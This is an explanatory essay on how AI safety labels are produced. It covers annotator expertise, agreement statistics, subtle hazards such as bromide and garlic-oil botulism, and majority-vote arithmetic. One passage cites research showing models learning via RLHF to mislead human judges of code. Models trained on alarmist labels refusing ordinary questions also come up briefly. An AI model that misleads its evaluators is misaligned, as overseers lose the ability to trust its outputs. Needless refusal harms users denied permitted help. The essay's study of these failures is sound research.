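# Subtle hazards and the expertise of safety annotators

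## How safety labels are made and who makes them

A safety label is a recorded judgement of whether a prompt or an AI system's response is harmful, or how harmful it is. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect thousands of these labels to train models, build filters, and measure how often a finished model gives a dangerous answer. People called annotators supply the labels. Most of them read text on a screen and pick from a short list of options.

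Annotators often need no special training to judge whether a response is safe, since any fluent speaker can recognise a threat or a slur. But people also ask chatbots about drug interactions, laboratory work, household chemicals and load-bearing walls, and some of the answers contain subtle hazards, which are dangers that only someone who knows the field can recognise. An annotator without the relevant training can read such an answer carefully, follow every instruction and still label it safe.

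### From the guideline to the label

Labelling starts from a written policy that defines harmful output. Some developers call theirs a constitution or a model specification, and annotators work from guidelines based on it. Some guidelines are much more detailed than others. In 2022, Glaese and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked annotators whether particular rules had been broken, including a rule against offering financial advice. In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote of helpfulness and harmlessness that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) places both papers under an "evidence" model, in which annotators' answers count as evidence about the question asked. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method described below.) On that reading, it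 matters a good deal whether the annotator is in a position to know the answer.

Developers differ in how they ask annotators to judge a model's responses to a prompt, such as a question about whether two medicines are safe to take together. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) collected details of these methods from the public documentation of six model families. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt. They scored each one from 1 to 7 for overall quality, answered a set of questions about it, including whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the set from best to worst. Anthropic's annotators saw two responses and chose one. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 also chose between two, recorded how strongly they preferred their choice, and marked whether both responses, one or neither was safe.

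A labeller would have to catch a subtle hazard when answering the question about harmful advice. A labeller who does not know how the two medicines interact can look it up or judge the response by how it sounds.

Often several people label the same response and the developer combines their answers. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, describe majority vote as the typical way to resolve disagreement. If two of three annotators choose "safe", the developer records the response as safe and discards the third label. The dissenter may have been careless, or may have been the only one who had studied pharmacology. To recover this lost information, Oesterling and colleagues, most of them at Apple, train small, readable models that predict each annotator's labels. They trace disagreement to three causes: annotators misunderstand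 the task, the policy's wording is ambiguous, or annotators hold different values. They don't list ignorance of the subject, which fits poorly under any of the three. An annotator can understand the task, work from an unambiguous policy, share the other annotators' values and still not know that a dose is too high.

Other projects do not decide labels by vote. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains models to classify text for safety, relied on six university students, each with a bachelor's degree and coursework in natural language processing. They all labelled the same 30 prompts first, to settle the guidelines. Each student then labelled a separate set of about 320 prompts on average, drawn from those an automatic filter had flagged as uncertain. Only one student labelled each of these prompts, so other annotators could not outvote a mistake.

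### What becomes of a label

In training, labels usually pass through a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses as annotators would. Its raw material is pairs. A ranking of K responses breaks down into K(K − 1)/2 of them, so a single InstructGPT ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons, less any ties. A common way to fit the scores, which Chalkidis finds in Google's report on its Gemma models, is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each response a score r and sets the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at

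P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either one. If one leads by two points, its chance is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards responses that score highly. The formula takes account only of the annotators' choices. If they tend to prefer a fluent answer containing a danger they haven't noticed to a fussier but safe one, the reward model will give the dangerous answer the higher score, and the chatbot will produce more answers like it.

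Developers also use labels to train safety classifiers, which sort new prompts or responses into harmful and harmless so that a product can block the harmful ones. Other labels go into benchmarks, which are fixed test sets for comparing models. These "gold labels" count as the correct answers, so a classifier loses a point for flagging a hazard that the annotators overlooked.

Human labels are slow to collect, so developers have moved part of the work to models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early version. People wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a response, and GPT-4 used it to sort responses into classes: a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a response with disallowed content, or a safe answer. These classifications provided an extra reward signal in training. A language model that labels or scores another model's responses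 is called a model judge. A rubric can help the judge apply the writer's knowledge to every response it scores, which is useful if the writer is, for example, a toxicologist. But if the rubric has only a single line for "disallowed content", the judge has to recognise that content without the writer's help.

### Who the annotators are

Crowd annotators are people a developer recruits without regard to their training in the subject they will judge. They may be well educated. Chalkidis notes that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and that 90 per cent of them had an undergraduate or master's education. OpenAI screened them for agreement with its own researchers in flagging sensitive content and ranking responses. Meta's tests for the people who wrote and graded responses for Llama 2 covered grammar,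 reading comprehension, sensitive topics and the guidelines. Bai and colleagues kept the most prolific workers and did not filter for agreement.

Research groups choose annotators in much the same way. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, hired 50 students at a top university in the region who had passed a trial of ten samples. *AfriGuard* (2026) recruited three native speakers for each African language it covers, preferring people with backgrounds in linguistics, language annotation and translation. These criteria are sensible for insults, threats and culturally loaded remarks, which mainly require knowledge of the language to judge, but they do not select for people who could judge a dose or a chemical reaction.

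A policy expert is instead thoroughly trained in a company's content rules, and knows when a question about weapons counts as history and when a refusal is too broad. But a policy expert may know the rule against dangerous medical advice without knowing which advice is dangerous. Meta says that content managers reviewed some of the Llama 2 annotations before training, and these managers come close to being policy experts.

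Domain experts have professional training in the subject itself. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) used six annotators with mental-health backgrounds: two PhD researchers, two licensed clinical counsellors, and two people with experience in labelling mental-health data. Labelling experience is useful but falls short of training to treat patients. A counsellor has the expertise to label a conversation about self-harm, but is no more qualified than a crowd annotator to label one about solvents.

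### Early admissions about expertise

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic researchers (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) had 324 crowdworkers in the United States try to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, a practice known as red teaming. They recruited 307 of the workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from Upwork. About 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of the 38,961 attempts. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used it for RLHF and for a simpler method that generated sixteen responses and kept the two the model scored as most harmless.

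The researchers listed as a limitation that some attacks, such as requests about weapons and illegal drugs, required domain expertise to evaluate, and wrote that "we were not sure whether or not they had the required domain expertise". A worker can see that such a request is improper, but judging whether the reply is dangerous or merely wrong requires knowledge of the chemistry.

Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking specialist outside organisations to do some of the red teaming, and giving crowdworkers a way to mark attacks that called for expertise. Marking would help more with openly technical requests than with innocent-looking ones, because workers must first suspect that a request needs a specialist.

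A year later OpenAI reported that it had engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, to attack GPT-4. Their findings let the company test the model in areas "which require niche expertise to evaluate". OpenAI also used the experts' recommendations and data in training, and collected more data to make the model refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. So by 2023 a leading developer had accepted that some judgements needed specialists. But OpenAI still relied on labellers for the routine comparisons behind the reward model, and it named underspecified instructions to them as one source of both unsafe answers and needless refusals.

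### What developers disclose

Companies have published less about their annotators since those papers. Chalkidis found that most of the detail about hiring and screening comes from the earliest reports in each company's series. OpenAI gave no further information on either for GPT-4 and its successors, and Meta gave none after Llama 2. Google's Gemini report mentions diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for some projects, along with industry guidelines on data work. Chalkidis found nothing on how Google chose annotators for Gemma or how Alibaba chose them for its Qwen models.

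*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish. The average score for data acquisition was 31 per cent, and OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored 10 per cent or less. Three questions in that category concern data made by people: its source, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, locations and protections. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the same project, lists all three as "Not disclosed" for OpenAI's o3 model. In the project's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, Anthropic states that it uses internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. It adds that workers on data platforms carry out preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Readers cannot tell from these statements whether a physician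 judged the medical answers.

The index also does not require companies to report their annotators' expertise. IBM could earn full marks for data acquisition without stating what its annotators had studied. Companies are a little more open about outside testing. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 name the parties they contract to evaluate risks. Those contractors may include specialists, but they test the models, and naming them does not show who labelled the training data. Academic projects such as *AfriGuard* and *Paved with True Intents* described their annotators' backgrounds in 2026, but their data sets are small enough for a handful of people to label. The leading companies do not disclose enough to work out what share of their safety labels comes from domain experts.

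### What agreement statistics measure

Without an independent source of correct answers, researchers commonly check labels against one another. Imagine that two annotators each label the same 100 responses, with this result:

| | B: harmful | B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: harmful** | 10 | 5 |
| **A: safe** | 5 | 80 |

The two annotators agree on 90 out of 100 responses. Both choose "safe" 85 per cent of the time, and two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745 of the cases. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

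The correction for chance matters most when harmful responses are rare. If two annotators label 100 responses, both choose "safe" for 98, and each flags one that the other passes, they agree 98 per cent of the time but never on a hazard. Kappa is then slightly below zero.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and for the table above it also comes to 0.61. Its advantage is that it can handle any number of annotators, missing labels and graded scales. For numerical ratings, such as severity from 0 to 4, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from raters or noise. If the responses contribute a variance of 3 and everything else contributes 1, the correlation is 3/4, or 0.75. One version ignores constant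 offsets, so a physician who always rates one point more severely than a lay colleague would count as agreeing perfectly with that colleague. Another version counts the offset as disagreement.

Published figures for agreement on safety labels are often modest. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate how successful each of 1,000 attacks had been, and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters. It was 0.32 on a five-point scale with the attacker's own rating included. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. Researchers also use kappa to compare model judges with human annotators. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found kappas between 0.12 and 0.38, and the judges overstated danger by a factor of two to four. Those judges were small open models,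 far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so the figures do not apply to a strong judge.

Low agreement between annotators means that some labels are wrong or the question is unclear, but high agreement is harder to interpret. When agreement was low for some languages in *AfriGuard*, the organisers told the annotators and asked them to review their work, without pointing to particular items. Agreement on safe versus unsafe then rose to a near-perfect level. The annotators had become more consistent with one another, perhaps because they corrected careless slips, but the higher agreement does not show whether they had also become more accurate.

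Two annotators can agree perfectly and still miss harmful responses. Suppose the annotators of the 100 responses in the table review their ten disputed cases and both correctly label all ten "harmful", which raises kappa to 1. A chemist then reads the 80 responses that both had passed from the start and finds a serious danger in eight. The annotators have caught 20 of the 28 harmful responses, or 71 per cent.

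## What makes a hazard subtle

The chemist in the example above finds subtle hazards that two careful annotators had missed. Whether a hazard is subtle depends on the reader as well as the text, so a pharmacist can easily spot a danger that a crowd annotator overlooks in the same sentence. It also depends on what the public knows. Most adults know from warning labels not to mix bleach with ammonia, so few annotators would approve a cleaning tip that combined them.

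### Contested, ambiguous and concealed hazards

Annotators can miss or dispute a hazard for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of a field. A hazard is contested when people know the facts but disagree about values. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety labels for AI-generated images, describes an image whose prompt invoked a racial slur. Every non-Black annotator labelled it unsafe, while every Black annotator labelled it safe.

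One way to tell a subtle hazard from a contested one is to give annotators the missing fact. If they learn that a dose is five times the maximum, nearly all who labelled the response safe will change their minds. If they share the facts and still disagree, the hazard is contested. Labels alone don't show which kind a hazard is. In one conversation that Oesterling and colleagues examined, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled the exchange unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. The researchers present this as a difference in perspective, and it may be. But the college-educated annotators may also have known more about when to see a doctor about a cough, or may have objected to anything resembling medical advice.

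An ambiguous hazard comes from unclear wording. Someone who asks a chatbot "how long can I leave it out?" may mean a cooked chicken or a houseplant, and a food scientist can't answer any better than anyone else until the person says which.

A concealed hazard is one that somebody has hidden, for example by putting a harmful request in professional jargon. *MENTOR* (2025), a paper on making models safer in specialised fields, uses the term "implicit domain risks" both for these requests and for requests from users who don't realise that what they want is unsafe. Grouping them makes sense for someone building a filter, since the words look harmless in both cases. The difference matters for annotators, because they can learn to watch for signs of a disguise, such as an oddly elaborate framing, but an innocent question with a dangerous answer has no such signs. The categories overlap, because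 jargon hides a request only from readers who don't understand the jargon.

### What the reader would have to know

The simplest subtle hazard is a wrong fact. A dose with a misplaced decimal point looks as plausible as the correct one, and only someone who knows the usual range will notice the error.

Other hazardous answers contain no false statements. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) has 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, collected from Reddit posts, each with a rubric written by researchers with more than ten years' experience in the area. One question was about copying a file into a cryptographic vault (an encrypted store) and deleting it securely. The models explained the value of a vault accurately but did not mention that adding a file to one leaves the original copy in place. A user who followed the advice would think the file was safe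 while the original was still exposed. Responses to that question scored 53 per cent on average, compared with 82 per cent for the whole benchmark. To notice the missing step, a reader would have to know already that it was needed.

Some hazards come from combining things that are each harmless alone. With drug interactions, for example, an annotator who looks up two medicines separately may find nothing wrong with either.

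Some advice is dangerous only in certain circumstances. Instructions for removing spyware from a phone suit most people, but if an abusive partner installed the spyware, removing it suddenly can provoke physical violence. Most of the models that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested gave the technical steps without acknowledging this. An expert's field matters here, because a security engineer could check and approve every step without noticing a danger that someone who works with victims of domestic abuse would see at once. Similarly, UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, notes a link between honey and infant botulism, a rare form of poisoning, so a snack with honey may be dangerous for a baby even if it is fine for a parent.

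The hardest hazard to judge is a legitimate method that can be misused. A text describing the method may be correct, complete and useful to almost everyone who reads it. To see the danger, a reader needs to know what else the method can do and how much the text would help someone who wanted to misuse it.

### Errors of omission and commission

Medicine distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission, and any of these types can involve either. In an error of commission, the harm comes from what an answer recommends, such as the wrong drug. In an error of omission, it comes from what the answer leaves out, such as a test the patient needed.

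*First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents a medical benchmark that covers harm from both action and inaction. For each of 100 clinical cases, 29 board-certified physicians were asked to judge the possible actions, and a "do nothing" option was included to measure the harm of inaction. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a later paper on evaluating medical AI, gives the results for 20 language models and four clinical tools. These systems' recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6 per cent of cases, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors.

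The imbalance may extend beyond medicine. Meiklejohn and colleagues give a breakdown for eleven of their models. These models missed between 11 and 21 per cent of the factual points that the experts wanted in an answer, though not every omission was dangerous. They made between 7 and 13 per cent of the misleading or harmful statements that the experts wanted kept out.

Omissions are especially hard for an untrained annotator to catch. An annotator who reads a strange recommendation can doubt it or look it up, but noticing a missing test requires already knowing that it belonged there.

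The models that Oesterling and colleagues trained to predict annotators' labels also take no account of what a text leaves out. Each one starts from "safe" and moves towards "unsafe" only if the text contains certain concepts, such as a weapon or a drug. The researchers excluded absences to avoid silly rules like "unsafe if it does not mention food". Even so, their models matched between 71 and 83 per cent of the labels that five language models gave, and between 76 and 91 per cent of the original labels in two public data sets. This is consistent with safety labels depending mostly on what a text mentions, but it does not prove that annotators ignore what is missing.

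A developer who counts only harmful statements may also misjudge which model is safest. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, found that models rank differently on omission than on commission. The paper suggests that this is because training penalises harmful statements and often ignores unhelpful silence, but it did not test this explanation. It also predicted that more intense safety training would go with a wider gap between the information a model can give and what it does give, but the results did not support this.

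### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common ingredient of over-the-counter medicines, and too much causes bromism, whose symptoms include paranoia and hallucinations. The man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay.

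The hospital's standard blood test registers high levels of bromide as chloride, so the man appeared to have too much chloride even though he had given it up. His doctors had to consult poison control staff and a clinical reference work before concluding that bromism was the most likely cause.

The doctors who reported the case never obtained the patient's chat log, so they don't know exactly what ChatGPT told him. Based on the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0, both long out of date. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answers included bromide. The response noted that context matters, but it included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

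An annotator would struggle to fault that response. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, perhaps including cleaning, so the response is hardly a factual error. It becomes dangerous only if the person plans to eat the bromide, and its main fault is the missing warning. Anyone who learns that bromide is poisonous will agree that it does not belong in food, so the hazard isn't contested. But it is partly ambiguous, because if the man asked only about replacing chloride, even a toxicologist might have read the reply as ordinary chemistry. The doctors thought it "highly unlikely" that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute, but that expert would have known why the patient was asking.

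The case report was published on 5 August 2025. When Live Science contacted OpenAI for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Terms like these leave users to recognize the danger themselves, and this user didn't know there was any.

### Garlic in oil

Garlic kept in oil is a clearer example, because the danger does not depend on what the user meant. Suppose a chatbot suggests covering peeled garlic with olive oil and keeping the jar beside the stove. To an annotator, this looks like a pleasant idea with two ordinary ingredients. Marler Clark's *Health Canada warns consumers about garlic in oil*, a food-safety law firm's account of an official warning, explains that spores of the bacterium that causes botulism are widespread but usually harmless,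 because they cannot grow in the presence of oxygen. Oil keeps the oxygen out, so the spores may grow at room temperature or after too long in the refrigerator, and the oil can still look, smell and taste the same.

This recipe contains a dangerous combination, a condition (the temperature) and an omission (it doesn't mention the refrigerator). A rule that treats a text as unsafe because of what it leaves out would be sensible here, though it usually isn't. A little general knowledge may even mislead. *Home canning and botulism*, by the CDC, the US public health agency, lists signs of contaminated food such as mould, a bad smell or a damaged container, but garlic oil may show none of them. Cooking experience won't necessarily help either, because Clemson HGIC, a university's home and garden service, counts chopped garlic in oil among the "more unusual" sources of outbreaks.

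An annotator can catch this hazard without a degree in microbiology. The CDC advises people to refrigerate homemade garlic oils and throw away what is left after four days, and an annotator who had read that advice would be well equipped. The knowledge that separates an expert from a lay reader can be a single fact that is easy to find for anyone who thinks to look. The sources differ slightly, however. The Canadian warning allows a week of continuous refrigeration, so a recipe that recommends using the oil within six days meets the Canadian standard but not the CDC's.

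### The fusion power generator

Specialists already knew the danger in the bromide and garlic cases. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, by John Wentworth, describes an imagined case where perhaps nobody has thought of it. A user asks a future language model, "GPT-N", to design a fusion power generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, the user shares the plans online, and the world gets clean power. But the design can also easily be turned into a bomb, and somebody is bound to work that out once the plans are in wide use. The model would have told the user this truthfully, but the user never thought to ask.

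This is an extreme case of a legitimate method that can be misused. The user means well and the plans contain no mistake. Wentworth concludes that a system is unsafe if its safety relies on a human asking the right questions. An annotator labelling the plans would be in the same position as the user. Under the guideline, the annotator might have to judge whether the response is harmful, but judging this well depends on asking a much more specific question that they have no reason to think of.

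However, societies have made many dangerous technologies safer by studying accidents and improving their tools, and AI systems could help them continue. That approach works best when the first accident is survivable and people can withdraw a bad design. Wentworth chose an example that meets neither condition, since nobody can take back published plans. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often real requests resemble it. It also assumes that the model doesn't mention a danger it could describe. A model trained to volunteer warnings would change the story, but the user would then have to judge a warning about physics they don't understand.

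### The argument for a consistent error

These cases suggest that labels from people without field knowledge will go wrong in a predictable way. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some dangerous text looks harmless.
2. Telling it from text that really is harmless takes knowledge of the field.
3. Most annotators lack that knowledge.
4. Their guidelines do not supply it.
5. Therefore their labels for such text will err consistently towards "safe".

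Current models still produce dangerous text that looks harmless. Meiklejohn and colleagues collected 40,500 responses from 18 models, including GPT 5.0 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 14 per cent scored below 65 per cent on the experts' rubrics. That figure is a loose upper bound on the share of dangerous responses, because responses also lost points for tone or for burdensome advice, such as throwing away a device that might have malware.

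The need for field knowledge is more debatable. Many policies bar whole topics, and an annotator who cannot follow a passage about explosives can still tell that it is about explosives. Recognising the topic may be enough in such cases, if the developer is willing to lose some harmless answers. But a chatbot barred from discussing cooking, table salt and phone settings would not be useful. Meiklejohn and colleagues make the related point that many safety benchmarks test whether a model will break policy when someone tries to make it, whereas their own questions come from honest people who may receive bad advice by accident.

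Many annotators are graduates, but their prompts may cover dozens of fields besides the one they studied. A developer can reduce this problem by letting annotators skip prompts they can't judge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, from December 2024, says that contractors who rated responses from Google's Gemini models used to have that option. New guidance reportedly told them not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One contractor replied that skipping was supposed to give the task "to someone better". Google answered that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

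The dispute was about ratings in general, and safety labels may follow other rules. Still, both versions of the guidance depend on the rater noticing that a prompt is specialised, and a garlic recipe doesn't look specialised.

Guidelines can supply the missing knowledge if an expert writes them for one question at a time, as the *HelpBench* researchers did with their rubrics. When a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, applied these rubrics, its scores on the factual criteria correlated at 0.96 with the researchers' own. But each rubric needed one expert to draft it and another to check it, often with extensive changes. Each also fits only one question, whereas a general policy has to cover prompts its writers have never seen.

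### Looking things up

Annotators can also search the web, but this may not make up for a lack of expertise. In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34 per cent right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing among the four options would have given 25 per cent. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed.

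GPQA makes searching look less useful than it often is, because its writers designed the questions to defeat search engines. By contrast, the CDC's advice on garlic is a short sentence in plain English. But the non-experts in the experiment also had an advantage, because they knew that each question had a difficult answer to find, whereas an annotator reading a dangerous recipe may not know there is anything to search for. The *HelpBench* researchers also consulted product documentation and tested some of the advice themselves, but they knew from years of experience which claims needed checking.

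Today an annotator might well ask a language model instead of searching the web. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on GPQA's hardest subset when the benchmark came out, and leading models have since scored higher than its human experts. These models can supply facts that an annotator would not find in half an hour of searching. But the annotator still needs a reason to ask and a way to judge the answer.

### Which way the errors run

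Annotators who don't know about a subtle hazard all lack the same reason to object, so they will wrongly choose "safe". Someone who has never heard of botulism in garlic oil will pass the recipe, and so will the next person who has never heard of it. Adding more annotators may therefore not help. Careless mistakes might roughly balance, because some annotators would wrongly choose "safe" and others "harmful".

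Telling annotators to choose "harmful" whenever they feel unsure would catch some subtle hazards, such as an unfamiliar chemical in a cleaning tip, but would do little about hazards in text that annotators feel sure is safe. It would also add to the opposite error, where harmless text looks dangerous because of its alarming vocabulary. Programmers routinely "kill" a "child process", which means stopping a task that another program started. A toxicologist may discuss a lethal dose to keep patients well below it. Annotators who don't know the field may label such text harmful, and a model trained on their labels will learn to refuse ordinary questions.

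There is little direct evidence for this opposite error. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot, each labelled by 123 people. Annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some systematically chose "unsafe" because the user had been harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. They had misunderstood the task, so this is not a clear case of missing field knowledge, but it does show that alarming content in one part of a conversation can affect the label for another.

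Annotators who pass the garlic recipe or block the toxicologist are judging a text by how dangerous it looks rather than how dangerous it is. The two mistakes don't cancel out, because they affect different texts. Even if the right proportion of texts were labeled "harmful", a chatbot trained on the labels could still recommend the recipe and turn the toxicologist away.

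## When annotators all miss the same hazard

If one annotator might pass a dangerous recipe, a developer can show it to several and take a vote. Whether this helps depends on how likely each annotator is to notice the danger. The mathematician Condorcet worked out the rule, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, each has the same probability p of being right, and their mistakes are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as more people vote. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter, and adding voters makes it worse.

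### The arithmetic of a vote

If n annotators read a hazardous response and each notices the hazard with probability p, the chance that a majority notices it is

P(majority) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n. Take five annotators who each notice the hazard with probability 0.3. The chance that exactly three notice it is 0.1323, the chance that exactly four do is 0.0284, and the chance that all five do is 0.0024, which makes 0.163 in total. Other cases work the same way:

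| Chance that each annotator notices | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.95 |

With the weaker annotators, paying for fifteen labels instead of one cuts a developer's chance of catching the hazard from 30 per cent to 5 per cent.

*Snorkel* (2017), a paper on training models from many unreliable labels, gives an upper limit on the error rate of independent crowd workers' combined vote. The limit shrinks exponentially as workers are added, even if some are less accurate than others, provided their average accuracy is above one half.

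Annotators can label most responses correctly and still miss most hazards. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 responses are hazardous, and that each annotator independently notices 30 per cent of the hazards and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless responses. A single annotator labels about 8,940 responses correctly, or 89 per cent. A majority vote of five labels about 9,830 correctly, or 98 per cent, because it removes nearly all the false alarms. But the number of hazards caught falls from 30 to about 16, and a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would not see that drop.

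### One flag is enough

The developer could instead treat a response as harmful if even one annotator flags it. The chance that all five miss a hazard is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.168, so this rule catches about 83 of the 100 hazards. However, the chance that none of the five wrongly flags a harmless response is only 0.59. The rule therefore raises about 4,050 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless responses. Requiring two flags gives a result in between:

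| Flags needed, out of five | Hazards caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 4,050 |
| 2 | 47 | 810 |
| 3 (majority) | 16 | 85 |

A chatbot trained directly on the one-flag labels would learn to treat about two fifths of harmless answers as dangerous. The rule is more useful for deciding what a specialist should read, although the specialist would have to read more than 4,100 responses to find the 83 hazardous ones. A lone flag is also very weak evidence, because only 36 of the roughly 3,280 responses with exactly one flag would be hazardous, which is 1.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of the whole set.

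### Mistakes that annotators share

All these figures depend on the assumption that annotators make their mistakes independently. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the usual version, in which the true label is the only thing about an item that affects an annotator's answer. An annotator who catches 30 per cent of harmful responses would then be as likely to catch garlic in oil as a death threat, since both have the true label "harmful". In practice, nearly all annotators may miss the garlic, even though nearly all will catch the threat.

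If every annotator recognises the same 30 of 100 hazards and misses the other 70, then a single annotator, a majority of five and the one-flag rule all catch the same 30. The majority caught only 16 when mistakes were independent, so it does better here, while the one-flag rule does much worse than its earlier 83. Adding annotators doesn't help under either rule. This is also true when the annotators are better. If they all recognise the same 70 hazards, a majority of fifteen catches 70, not the 95 it would catch if their mistakes were independent.

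Real annotators probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked students of computer science and electronic engineering to judge whether programs written by a model were correct. The students' judgements correlated 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If the truth were all their judgements had in common, the correlation between two students would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The much higher figure suggests that the same programs often fooled them. The students were experienced Python programmers and could run the code, so people with training can share mistakes too.

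### Where crowds match experts

The best evidence for crowds comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to do five language tasks that experts had already done, and collected ten answers for each item. For one task, they paid two dollars in total for 7,000 ratings of how strongly 100 news headlines expressed emotions such as anger and joy. On average, the combined ratings of four workers agreed with a panel of experts as well as one expert's ratings did.

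In another task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority disagreed with the experts on only one passage, where nine of the ten workers chose a different answer and those nine turned out to be right.

Crowds did less well on surprise, where it took nine workers to match an expert, and on fear, where even ten could not. Still, the results show that a small group of untrained people can sometimes replace an expert at very little cost.

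Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected to be "natural and learnable for non-experts". Anyone who reads English well can tell a company president from a head of state, so most mistakes come from haste or misreading, and different workers make them on different items. Voting is good at removing such mistakes. The emotion ratings suit averaging even better, because the correct answer was an average of several people's impressions. Even the experts agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.58 between one expert and the rest. But whether garlic oil can cause botulism does not depend on anyone's impression of the recipe. The study is good evidence for using crowds to label insults and threats, but provides little evidence about hazards that most of the crowd has never heard of.

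### Inferring skill from agreement

A developer can also give more weight to better annotators. Snow and colleagues did this by checking each worker against a small set of expert labels. They gave more weight to the votes of accurate workers and none to the votes of workers whose answers were pure noise. If a worker was wrong more often than right, they counted the vote for the opposite answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on a task about the order of events.

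Often there are no expert labels to check against. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a method for such cases in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They studied patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method can start from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's choice for each item. It then estimates how often each observer departs from the guess, and uses those error rates to make a better guess that gives more weight to the more reliable observers. It repeats these two steps until the answers stop changing.

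This works well if the first guess is mostly right. But suppose four crowd annotators and a food microbiologist label 1,000 recipes, 20 of which carry a risk of botulism that only the microbiologist recognises. The majority vote labels all 20 safe. Judged against that first guess, the crowd annotators made no mistakes on these recipes and the microbiologist raised 20 false alarms. In the next round the microbiologist's flags count for less, so the 20 recipes look even safer. The microbiologist may still score well on the other 980, but that will seldom outweigh four colleagues who agree with one another.

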